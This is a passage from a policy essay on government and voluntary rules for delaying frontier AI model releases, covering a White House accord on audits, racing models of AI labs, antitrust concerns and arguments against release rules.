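Later that month the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Both companies asked for a predictable procedure. In August the federal review was still voluntary, and Axios reported that the government had not published the details.

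An official delay can weaken a lab's motive to signal leadership by releasing early, because investors won't take the delay as a sign that the lab has nothing to show. They may even take the government's concern as proof that the model is powerful. But if the process is unpredictable, a lab may expect stricter treatment next month and so have a reason to release this month.

On September 29 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan examines in detail. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, create an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. In December Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to set up their teams and hire auditors.

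In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits could still persuade labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

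The accord also does not limit how fast labs develop AI, and it does not require them to publish audit results. An auditor might persuade a board to postpone a dangerous release, but outsiders might never hear about it.

Several proposals would go further and let the government block a model's release. Amodei wants Congress to grant this power for models that pose an unacceptable risk, with a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

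Mandatory approval before release would be harder to evade than a voluntary promise and would bind rivals within the same country. Labs might also compete to win approval first as a signal of technical leadership. They would then submit models as early as they could, but they could not shorten the official tests. Passing would show investors that a model was safe enough to sell, but not that it was better than a rival's.

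### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which generally forbids agreements that restrict competition. Amodei wrote in a September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

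Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs to delay releases, because companies that cared nothing about safety would want them too. In Qi's model, waiting together raises each lab's income by about two-thirds, even without counting any safety benefit. But customers in the model also get much better products than they would if the labs raced, so higher income for the labs does not necessarily mean that customers are worse off.

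Antitrust law leaves labs some room to cooperate. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of certain research ventures and standard-setting, instead of condemning them automatically. Labs would probably face less legal risk if they agreed on how to test for hacking ability than if they agreed not to release before a certain month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

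A law that requires every lab to wait avoids much of the problem, because the labs don't have to reach an agreement with each other. Until such a law exists, fear of being sued makes labs less likely to promise jointly to wait, so each is left to make promises on its own, which are the hardest to keep.

### The case against rules on release

Rules on release can protect established companies. An established lab can keep selling its older models during a six-month review, whereas a startup with a single model would have no income. The startup would also lose its best chance to show investors what it can do. Large companies may also help write the standards, since the accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set them. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would exempt most startups, but not one about to overtake the leaders.

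Foreign rivals may not have to wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a foreign lab releases an equally dangerous model, an American delay no longer protects anyone from misuse, and American labs may have lost customers for nothing. A two-month wait would use up only part of that lead, but a wait of several years would require an international agreement. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take several years, and wants the United States to pause and negotiate with China.

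Delaying an American release could also slow some foreign competitors. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Rivals can't copy a model this way until they have access to it, but they can still do their own research, so a delay would hold back imitators more than labs with good ideas of their own.

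Finally, people lose the benefits of an AI model while they wait for it. In Qi's model, releasing late does less harm than releasing early. Society loses 7% of the net benefit if both labs release at 4.00 instead of the best date of 2.64, and 29% if they release too early by the same amount, at 1.28. But these figures assume that better AI models are safer and that a year's delay reduces their value by only about a tenth. If an AI model could help to find a treatment for a fatal disease, the patients who died during that year would lose far more. A regulator could reduce this loss by letting hospitals and researchers use the model before its general release, if they could keep it secure.
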